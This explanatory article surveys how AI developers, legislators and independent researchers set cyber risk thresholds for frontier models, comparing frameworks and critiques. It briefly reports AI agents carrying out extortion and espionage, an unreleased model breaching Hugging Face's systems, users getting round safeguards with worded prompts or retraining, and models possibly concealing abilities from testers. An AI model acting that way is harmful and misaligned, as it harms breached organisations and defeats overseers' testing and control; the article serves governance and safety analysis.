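# Independent proposals for AI cyber risk thresholds

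## What a cyber risk threshold is and who sets one

A cyber risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model may increase the danger of cyberattacks before its developer must strengthen its safeguards, restrict access to it or stop developing it. These limits apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which can write software, search it for flaws and operate other programs with little supervision. A model that helps defenders find and repair a weakness can also help intruders exploit it, so anyone who sets a threshold has to decide how much of this skill is too much, and for which users.

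Attackers already use AI models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes two cases that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in 2025. Early that year, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and hold it to ransom. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access points, broke into networks and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group running an espionage campaign in which the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

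Most thresholds now in use are in safety frameworks, the policies AI companies publish to describe severe risks and the safeguards tied to them. Universities, non-profits and government institutes have proposed their own thresholds, or methods for deriving them, partly because companies that set their own thresholds also decide when they have reached them.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

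The word "threshold" is used for two different things. One is a risk threshold, which is a limit on acceptable risk, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template for a cyber risk threshold, in which the likelihood that criminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Filling in X and Y, for example with $1 billion and one percentage point (invented figures), turns the template into a rule that someone could break. Older industries have similar rules. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

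A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which further safeguards or restrictions become necessary. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it can automate a cyber operation from beginning to end against a reasonably well-defended target. This definition doesn't include a probability or a sum of money, so a tester can try to find out whether a model has the ability without knowing how many criminals would use it or what they would destroy.

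This is the main reason companies have preferred capability thresholds. Koessler and her co-authors, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, consider risk thresholds more principled but judge current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide a release. They advise using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds to decide releases.

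Some rules use a cruder trigger, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Koessler and colleagues would use training compute only as a first filter, because it is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger.

### Baselines, uplift and tests

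The danger from an AI model is judged against a baseline, which is the level of harm or attacker success used for comparison. Companies have chosen different baselines. Amazon considers what a model adds beyond other publicly available research or tools. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, and that OpenAI specifies no baseline in its cyber thresholds. OpenAI does use one earlier, when it decides which risks to track. The harm must be one that nobody could cause with existing tools, and OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example.

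A baseline of 2021 tools attributes to a new model everything that AI has changed since then. If the baseline is instead what is public today, which presumably includes rival models, only what the new model adds is counted, and the baseline rises with every release. Many small increments could then add up to a large change without any single model crossing the threshold.

Uplift is the improvement over the baseline that an attacker gains from using an AI model. If two in ten novices can break into a test network unaided and five in ten can with a model's help, the uplift is three in ten. Uplift can also be lower cost, greater speed or more attacks per attacker.

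Evidence on uplift and ability comes largely from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score, and cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that testers can safely let a model attack. The most important range for the independent proposals is The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A model can score well on a benchmark of separate puzzles by solving most of them, but an intruder who fails at one necessary step may never reach the target. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the range as the best public proxy for multi-step autonomous attacks, though not as a direct estimate of how often real crimes would succeed.

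Any such result also depends on the token budget, which is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model may process and produce in one test run. The budget is a proxy for computing effort. A model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a larger one, so a threshold such as "the model completes the range" is incomplete without a stated budget. OpenAI accepts the general point in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which treats a one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model.

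Finally, the same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on its release condition, which is how its developer makes it available: as open weights that anyone may copy and alter, to the public through the developer's own service, to vetted users only, or for internal use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges from a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations. The safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Those for verified defenders blocked 46 at some point, and four succeeded. For approved teams that carry out authorised attacks, the safeguards blocked nothing and the model completed 34 of the 50. A capability threshold concerns this last result, which shows what the model can do when nothing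 is blocked, while the risk depends on who gets which kind of access and how well the blocks hold against someone determined to get round them.

### The Seoul commitments

The 2024 AI summit in Seoul did much to shape companies' current thresholds. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, promising to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Governments adopted a parallel statement that they intended to identify the level at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without suitable safeguards.

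The companies' commitment, as Koessler and colleagues quote it, lets a signatory define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. A signatory could therefore keep its promise without quantifying a probability or a loss.

Not all signatories set a cyber threshold. Jackson and colleagues reviewed the signatories' frameworks for their January 2026 paper and found that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk without specifying a threshold for it. Elon Musk's xAI relied on what it called a "basic refusal policy" and planned to publish thresholds later. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Seoul process has not produced an authoritative set of thresholds that everyone accepts. Governments had asked industry, academia and civil society to help produce one.

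### What the companies have written

Five companies' positions are the usual points of comparison. The table summarizes each company's trigger. Several of the triggers mention zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. An exploit is a working method of attack through a flaw.

| Company and level | Document | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws |
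| OpenAI, Critical | Same | With tools, the model finds and develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention; or it devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) | The model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
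| Meta, Cyber 1 to 3 | Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network; automated zero-day attacks on popular software before defenders can patch it; widespread economic damage through fraud |
| Magic, Critical | AGI Readiness Policy, version 1.0 (2024) | The model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold, among other triggers |
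| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (May 2025) | A category for sophisticated destructive attacks, with the exact threshold deferred |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets different requirements for its two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs security controls during development and safeguards against misbehaviour by users before external release. In the cyber category, it also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026 that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical cyber threshold, and tied the release to stronger safeguards.

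By then OpenAI was revising the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite came after one of the company's unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, used milder wording. It promised to "evolve" the framework to bring safeguards together across training and deployment and to better reflect future models, but gave no new wording on cyber risk.

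OpenAI was still using the old levels in November 2026. It rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and its predecessor High, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. The explanation of Critical in The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, follows the first half of the 2025 definition almost phrase for phrase. Version 2 therefore appears to have still been in force going into December, with its replacement pending.

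OpenAI also has a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it keeps to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. This document has three cyber tiers. Tier 2 repeats most of the wording of High and adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations", while tier 3 repeats Critical. Rewriting the Preparedness Framework would not by itself change these tiers, so OpenAI could for a while have two differently worded thresholds for the same risk.

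Google DeepMind's single level is hard to classify. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI companies, lists it as a capability threshold. Anterola and colleagues call it outcome-oriented, because the trigger is additional expected harm and the model's abilities matter only as a means to it. Theirs seems the better reading. They point out that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High without reaching Google DeepMind's level, if its abilities were real but the extra harm fell short of severe. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe scale" in the sentence that defines the level. Anterola and colleagues used version 3.0 for their July 2026 comparison.

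Meta starts with outcomes and then identifies the abilities that would produce them. For Cyber 1, the outcome is the takeover of a fully patched company network protected by multi-factor authentication. The attack must run without human help, and either cost significantly less than the same service on the black market or take little time. Meta looks for the ability to succeed at complex hacking contests at a professional level. Cyber 2 concerns flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. Cyber 3 covers scams in which the fraudster spends weeks winning a victim's trust. None of the other four companies in the table has a threshold for fraud.

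Magic, a small developer of coding models, has the most numerical wording of the five. Besides the tenfold cost reduction, its policy describes a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Despite these figures, an auditor would still need to know how much a zero-day cost such attackers before the model was available, and to put a number on "substantial".

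In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic described a cyber operations category covering the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks. It added that the exact threshold and the required safeguards were "not clear at present". The Frontier Model Forum and Jackson and colleagues both reproduce the description as a capability threshold but omit that caveat, which makes the old policy look firmer than it was. Anterola and colleagues quote the caveat and claim that Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0 (February 2026) without ever settling the threshold or the safeguards.

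Anthropic's own text supports them. The table of thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and is apparently still current, covers known types of chemical and biological weapon, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development, but has no entry for cyberattacks. The changes that Anthropic (2026) lists for versions 3.1 to 3.3 don't include removing a cyber category, which suggests that the "comprehensive rewrite" in version 3.0 removed it.

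Anthropic still has some cyber limits. It addresses statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents, and Jackson and colleagues report that one of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, contains risk tiers for AI-enabled cyber offences. The company also restricts cyber work by level of access, as the benchmark figures above illustrate. The cyber category it dropped from its main voluntary policy was only under watch and had never committed it to a particular safeguard. Anthropic also loosened the policy itself at the same time. Under version 2.2 it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but since version 3.0 the strictest measures have been recommendations to the whole industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of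 AI (GovAI), adds that the company dropped its commitment to pause but lowered none of its existing safeguards.

### The line in the statutes

Legislators have also set a threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, both use the concept of catastrophic risk. According to Anterola and colleagues, this means a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with the California law. The framework uses nearly the same figures, more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses "arising from a single incident", but its paraphrase leaves out serious injury.

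The restriction to a single incident can exclude very large cyber harms. A worm that destroyed $1.5 billion of equipment in one outbreak would count, but ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each, totaling $2 billion, would not unless a court treated them as one event. Meta's Cyber 3 covers this kind of cumulative harm from fraud.

The definition is only half complete as a risk threshold because it sets a specific severity but describes likelihood only in words, such as "foreseeable and material" risks in OpenAI's version. The severity is also far lower than in OpenAI's voluntary policy, which defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The policy's monetary threshold is at least a hundred times higher.

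### Who counts as independent

In this comparison of thresholds, an independent actor is an organisation outside the AI companies and their trade bodies. Universities and research non-profits clearly qualify, though other cases are less obvious. Jackson and colleagues belong to a Berkeley research centre, and the paper by Anterola and colleagues comes from Brown University and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'Intelligence Artificielle in France.

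The Frontier Model Forum's limits count as company limits because companies propose them for themselves through an association. The Forum based its cyber report on discussions among experts from its member firms, and the report is valuable as a record of the firms' shared views. They agree on two triggers: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can conduct a whole attack without human intervention. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has settled what "significant" help means.

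Evaluators that work for or inside developers are harder to classify, because the same organisation may propose its own thresholds and also assess models for a developer. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has proposed its own tiers for AI-enabled cyber offences, which Jackson and colleagues cite as independent work. In November 2026 METR was also among the first assessors to work inside OpenAI, with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication, which suggests that the company thinks the arrangement needs safeguards. It makes sense to classify the work rather than the organisation. An evaluator acts independently when it devises and publishes its own threshold, but if it is paid to check a model against the developer's threshold, even an honest check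 is a second opinion on a company limit.

Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute are separate from the AI companies and sell nothing to them, so their tests and any thresholds based on them count as independent. Their weakness is that they can test a model before its release only if the developer agrees, and the developer can influence which version they see, for how long and with which safeguards switched off.

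## What outside reviews found in company thresholds

Much of the outside work on company thresholds has started from published policies, because anyone can read them, while testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the only three detailed ones that companies had released before the Seoul summit. A month later, in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed that outsiders grade such policies from A to F on seven criteria, divided into 21 indicators. They included a sample grading to show how the rubric works, but left the real grading to others.

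By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies share broad commitments to test models for severe risks and to reduce those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. Two companies could make all of these commitments and still disagree about how good at hacking a model has to be before any of them apply.

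Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley took up that question for cyber risk alone. They started with the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by then. Six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework, and the limited disclosures of IBM and Samsung did not meet the review's criteria. Of the other twelve, eight had wording on cyber thresholds that the team could compare, including Anthropic, although its cyber category had no settled threshold. The team read each company's wording closely, tabulated it, and looked for recurring elements, but did not assign scores.

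### Six recurring elements

The team found six elements that companies use to decide whether a model's hacking ability calls for more safeguards.

| Element | What it covers | Companies the team lists |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actors | How skilled the attacker is whom the model helps | Low skill: Microsoft. Moderate: Amazon. High: Meta, Microsoft, Google DeepMind |
| Novel strategies | Attack methods that nobody has used before | OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic |
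| Exploits and zero-days | Finding unknown flaws and turning them into working attacks | Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Magic, OpenAI |
| Infrastructure | Easier high-impact attacks on industrial or national systems | OpenAI, Microsoft, Magic, xAI |
| Multi-stage operations | Carrying out complex attacks that take many steps | OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft |
| Complete automation | Whole attacks without human intervention | OpenAI, Meta |

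The table is more useful for its list of threshold components than for its count of the companies using each one. Amazon's threshold concerns the discovery of "new, high-value vulnerabilities", which are effectively zero-days, yet Amazon is missing from the zero-day row. Magic is missing from the row on threat actors, although its policy describes both an expert attacker and a talented undergraduate. G42, an Emirati company and one of the eight, doesn't appear at all. These omissions are probably judgement calls about borderline wording, and they don't change the main finding that companies build their thresholds from the same few components.

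Companies respond very differently once a model reaches a threshold. Some restrict who can use the model or access its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Others rely on expert attempts to break it and on monitoring after release. Still others rely on training it to refuse harmful requests or on automated filters.

### Five flaws, and one sentence read two ways

Jackson and colleagues find five flaws in how companies put these parts together. One is focusing too much on novel threats, such as Meta's scenario of an automated takeover of a fully patched company network, which they considered improbable in January 2026. They worry that a company watching for this will overlook AI making ordinary attacks cheaper and more common. Part of the criticism is already out of date, because within about eight months OpenAI announced that Astra had met its Critical threshold, which concerns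 attacks on hardened systems. The worry about ordinary attacks still applies, though less to Microsoft than to the others. Microsoft has a medium level for models that partly automate phishing and similar low-level attacks. The Berkeley table leaves this level out, but the table of thresholds in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) includes it.

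Another flaw is the yes-or-no cut-off. Models are classed as dangerous or safe depending on which side of the line they fall, even though the same model may fail at an attack nine times and succeed on the tenth. The Berkeley paper proposes a statistical model for attaching probabilities to thresholds instead.

The other three flaws are vague qualifiers such as "meaningful" and "material", unclear baselines, and unclear scope, meaning a reader cannot tell whether the company is judging the model's raw ability or what a particular kind of attacker could do with it. These flaws cause trouble even in a fairly careful threshold such as Amazon's. A model crosses that threshold if it gives "material uplift" over public research and tools, enough to "enable" a moderately skilled actor to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Public research and tools serve as the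 baseline, and Amazon describes the actor as having, for example, an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations.

Suppose a large trial gives people of this level two weeks to find and exploit a new flaw in widely used software (all figures are invented). 15% succeed with public tools and 30% with the new model, although most of those who succeed with the model have to repair its exploit code by hand.

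One assessor decides that the model has reached the threshold. The success rate has doubled, which is material in any ordinary sense, and a substantial group of people succeeded only because of the model. A second assessor, with the same results, decides that it hasn't. Most participants fail even with the model, so it doesn't "enable" the typical moderately skilled actor, and an exploit that somebody has to repair by hand isn't automated. The assessors may also disagree about the 15% success rate without the new model. If the public tools include a rival's model that came out last month, that rate might be 25%, and the uplift falls from fifteen percentage points to five.

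To settle the matter, Amazon would have to specify the smallest increase that counts and how much human help is compatible with automation, and provide a dated list of the tools in the baseline. Neither assessor has made a mistake, and running the trial again would not settle it.

### How accepted risk can rise step by step

The choice of baseline matters more over a series of releases than for any single one. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on work by Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, object to comparing each new model with earlier AI systems instead of with what people can do without AI. They think this comparison gradually makes intolerable risk look normal.

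Suppose a company will release any model that raises novices' success rate at some attack by no more than five percentage points over the best model already available. Without AI, the rate is 10%. The first model brings it to 14%, the second to 18%, and the tenth to 50%. Each model passes because it adds only four points. If the company had kept comparing with the original 10%, the second model would have failed because it raised the rate by eight points. In general, a limit of *d* points per release allows a total rise of up to *n* × *d* points after *n* releases if the baseline moves, but only *d* points if it stays fixed. This can happen without any company being reckless, but it happens faster when several companies release models in turn, and the least careful company can move the baseline for all the others.

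Several companies' safety policies make safeguards or thresholds depend on what competitors do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised in 2026), found clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that let the company judge its safeguards against those of competitors. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer released similarly dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the ground that Anthropic would add little to the risk. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model that only matches a rival's might never reach it.

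Google DeepMind's position is less clear. The study reports that version 3.0 of its framework, unlike version 2.0, lets the company justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. But Anterola and colleagues found that the company's thresholds use a world without generative AI as their baseline. These findings can both be true if the company uses the fixed baseline to judge whether a model has reached the threshold, then considers competitors when deciding whether to release it. Release decisions, which the threshold is supposed to control, could then drift even though the threshold itself stayed fixed.

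There is a decent argument for the moving comparison. If people can already download an equally capable model for free, a company that withholds its own under a fixed threshold prevents little harm and loses ground to less careful rivals. But this argument only concerns the harm one more release adds, not how much AI-enabled crime is tolerable in total. A company could address both by measuring each model against its predecessors and against a baseline without AI. Anthropic's old clause partly addressed the total by committing the company, if it used the clause, to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government for regulation.

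### The numbers companies have used

Fixed quantities would make this kind of drift easier to spot. Besides Magic's tenfold cost reduction and Meta's month of expert work, Jackson and colleagues cite xAI's definition of a catastrophic malicious event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. xAI's figures measure harm, whereas Magic's and Meta's measure what a model can do. xAI also hasn't specified how likely such an event may become before the company has to act.

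OpenAI has dropped the most testable number. According to the Berkeley review, the 2023 beta version of its framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks, for instance by halving the time they needed. An evaluator could check this by timing skilled people with and without the model. The number is missing from the current version, and the reviewers don't know why. One possible reason is that a good coding assistant might double the speed of many routine tasks without making a serious attack much more likely, so the test would have classed models as high-risk too early. That would have been a reason to choose harder tasks or a higher multiple. OpenAI still uses numbers in its threshold for AI self-improvement, which refers to a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

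Stelling and colleagues found a similar retreat at Google DeepMind. Version 2.0 of its framework had two cyber thresholds with quantitative benchmarks, while version 3.0 had only one, with no quantitative benchmarks. The xAI case looks worse. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, and in August it published the final framework without those thresholds. This sequence doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 exceeded them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may drop a threshold because it has learned that the threshold was badly calibrated. But outsiders can't distinguish such a correction from a weakening of standards unless the company explains the change, as Anthropic did at length when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

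### Scoring risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the most risk that a company is willing to accept, so it plays the same role as a risk threshold. One example in the study by Lily Stelling and five colleagues is a chance of less than 1% per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. They did the study at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, each on a scale from 0 to 100%. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others checked it. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

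The criteria come from an earlier paper that Campos, Papadatos and Murray helped write, which drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four equally weighted dimensions, one of which is risk analysis and evaluation. Setting a risk tolerance accounts for 35% of that dimension, or 8.75% of the total score. Four-fifths of the tolerance score is split equally between three criteria: whether the company describes its tolerance at least in words, whether it adds probabilities, and whether it gives both severity and probability as numbers. The remaining fifth depends on how the company sets the tolerance, such as whether it consults the public or regulators.

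| Company | Overall score | Risk tolerance | Described in words | Partly numerical | Fully numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The other six companies scored between 3% and 7% on risk tolerance, and all twelve scored zero on the criterion for a fully numerical tolerance. Even the 10% scores are generous, since Meta received one for saying it hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits. Risk tolerance has so little weight that a company can do well overall with a low score on it. Anthropic came first with 34% overall but scored only 7% on risk tolerance.

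In the same study, a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%. It would score only 23% on risk tolerance, because there is little good practice to copy.

These scores cover all severe risks, including cyber, and measure companies against industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. The reviewers accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. I think companies are only partly excused for leaving out probabilities that nobody can estimate well, although Koessler and her co-authors come close to saying they are right to do so. A company chooses its own tolerance, so it can decide that a 1% annual chance of a given loss is too much before it knows how to measure that chance, even though it can't yet show that it has stayed below the limit.

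SaferAI also disclosed a possible conflict of interest, since it had helped write G42's framework, which came third overall with 24%. G42 got 7% on risk tolerance, the same as Amazon and Microsoft.

### The industry's account

The Frontier Model Forum conceded much of the criticism in its cyber report, published in February 2026, a month after the Berkeley review. Its member firms have not defined "significant" help. They also have little agreement on what security "best practice" means, which matters for every threshold that refers to hardened or well-protected targets. They haven't settled how test results translate into risk, or how to compare a little help for thousands of novices with a lot of help for one capable group.

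The Forum differs from the reviewers mainly on how to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It thinks a single test will rarely show this, so firms should judge from the accumulated results of many. It suggests checking whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at planning attacks, finding zero-days, developing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target on its own. Developers often run such tests before and after adding safeguards, and again close to release. This partly answers the Berkeley complaint about scope, because the early tests cover the model without safeguards and the later ones cover the product people will use.

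Weighing many results is also more sensible than relying on one score. But the Forum admits that nobody knows which combination of evidence is enough, so an outsider with every test result still couldn't work out the verdict. The comparison with "other available" resources also means that the baseline again moves as those resources change.

The Forum says more than the reviewers do about how models help defenders. Developers already use their models to search widely used open-source programs for unknown vulnerabilities, and some give vetted defenders access to abilities that they withhold from the public. None of the five flaws that the Berkeley reviewers found concerns these benefits, and a threshold set without considering them could hold back a model that would have prevented more attacks than it caused.

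The Forum has no method for weighing benefits against risks. It wants security experts and policymakers, among others, to have a say in what trade-off is acceptable. Until they do, a company can cite a large but unmeasured benefit to offset almost any measured risk. The Forum also warns that the strongest defensive tools may reach only well-resourced organisations, and that small ones may fail the vetting.

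### What documents cannot show

All these reviews assess what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that this can mislead, since a company may do more than it publishes or fail to do what it has published. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A high score also doesn't mean that a threshold is in the right place. A company that defines its threshold clearly but sets it too high to catch a dangerous model would still earn the points.

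The choice of documents also matters. SaferAI scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a website that rates the same companies on a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. For Anthropic, SaferAI reviewed version 2.2 of the main policy because it considered that policy more comprehensive than Anthropic's separate compliance framework. This makes the review less useful for cyber risk, because the cyber tiers are in the compliance framework and Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2.

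California's SB 53 should make large developers more likely to follow their own frameworks, since they face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. What counts as a violation is legally unclear. Violations are easier to identify when a framework uses the wording "more than twofold" than when it uses "meaningful", so the law may give companies a reason to keep the vague wording that the reviewers want them to replace.

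## Limits argued from principle

Outside reviewers can show that a company's threshold is vague, but they can't learn from its documents where the threshold should be. Several groups instead start by deciding which outcomes society should refuse, then look for signs that a model is making one of them more likely. A limit derived this way can be morally persuasive but still useless to a tester if it's unclear what observation would show that a model had crossed it.

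### Berkeley's intolerable risks

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and job losses. Their paper came from the same Berkeley centre as Jackson and colleagues' paper, and Raman and Jackson worked on both. They call a risk intolerable if it threatens severe harm to public safety, human rights, equality or the economy, or an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". People from universities, industry, government and civil society discussed the work at a roundtable in November 2024 and a workshop that December. The first draft covered only malicious uses of a model's abilities, and the final version added slower harms such as large-scale discrimination.

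The team wants to prevent intolerable harm rather than respond to it afterwards, and would accept "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than wait for better data. A threshold should be specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources reach the same verdict. It should also respond to substantial increases in risk, which the team defines as more than just detectable, because developers would have a reason to run insensitive tests if every measurable increase counted as intolerable. A 10% gain in accuracy alone, for example, might be detectable without being significant, but developers should treat it as a reason to investigate further.

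The team recommends three thresholds for cyber risk but doesn't prescribe a test for any of them, so the second column lists the most natural candidates.

| Berkeley's wording | What would show that a model had crossed it | When anyone could see it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has "sufficient expertise and ingenuity" to assist in creating "novel and/or highly sophisticated attacks" | Testers use the model to build an attack that they couldn't build without it, and experts judge the attack new or highly sophisticated | Before release |
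| Its capabilities "across knowledge, tool use, and ease of access shift tactics, techniques, and procedures" of attackers, "outpacing cyberdefense development" | Attackers change their methods because of the model, and defenders take longer to adapt than before | Mostly after release |
| It makes attacks cheaper or more effective against "previously unaffected targets", which changes the threat landscape significantly | Criminals attack kinds of victim that they used to leave alone, and investigators can trace the change to the model | Mostly after release |

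The second and third thresholds fit badly with the aim of preventing harm in advance, because no one can observe attackers changing their methods or picking new victims until those attackers have access to the model. By then, a developer can still switch off a model it hosts but can't recall open weights.

A tester could check the first threshold in advance, but it is easy to cross, because a model that writes one useful component has arguably assisted in creating a sophisticated attack. The threshold also doesn't define how much help is "sufficient". Less than a year later, Jackson, Raman and their co-authors criticised companies for vague qualifiers and for concentrating on novel threats, both of which are faults in their own earlier thresholds.

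Raman and colleagues offer a template and say they don't explicitly draw red lines. They expect whoever adopts a threshold to add a stated risk tolerance and an estimate of likelihood. Jackson and colleagues went further in 2026, calling for testable thresholds built on measurable probabilities and connected to harms.

### The margin of safety

Raman and colleagues would set each threshold well short of the outcome it is meant to prevent. One reason is that tests can miss some of a model's abilities, particularly if the model conceals them or the testers lack the right tools. Another is that users can bypass virtually all safeguards with cleverly worded prompts or remove them with further training, so the team thinks some thresholds should ignore safeguards. Computing power is also getting cheaper, so more people will be able to retrain an open model.

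The margin a threshold provides depends partly on how the developer treats statistical uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is an uplift of ten percentage points, and a trial has 400 people working with a model and 400 without it (all figures are invented). If 16% of the first group and 10% of the second break into a test network, the estimated uplift is six points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly one to eleven. The model passes if the developer compares the threshold with the six-point estimate, but fails if the developer uses the upper end of the interval. Raman and colleagues describe both rules. When the interval includes the threshold, they would have the developer run a larger study. With four times as many people and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about four to eight points, and the model would pass under either rule.

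For open-weights models, the team suggests a threshold such as halfway to human expert level. On a benchmark of separate tasks, that could mean half the experts' score. The threshold is harder to interpret for an attack in which each step depends on the one before, because a model that gets halfway through may achieve nothing, and a small improvement may then let it finish.

The team is less strict about cyber risk than about biological or chemical weapons. Software makers can usually issue a patch faster and more cheaply than governments can build physical defences, so it may make sense to set a firm limit earlier for these weapons and adapt more gradually for cyber risk. That reasoning holds only while defenders keep up, and Berkeley's second cyber threshold is based on the possibility that they will stop doing so.

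### Refusing a release

In June 2025, the same five authors published a shorter argument, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), in response to signs that models were close to the companies' own thresholds. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its early-warning alert for cyberattacks, and that a revision within months might reach the full threshold. It also said it was speeding up its safeguards. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next.

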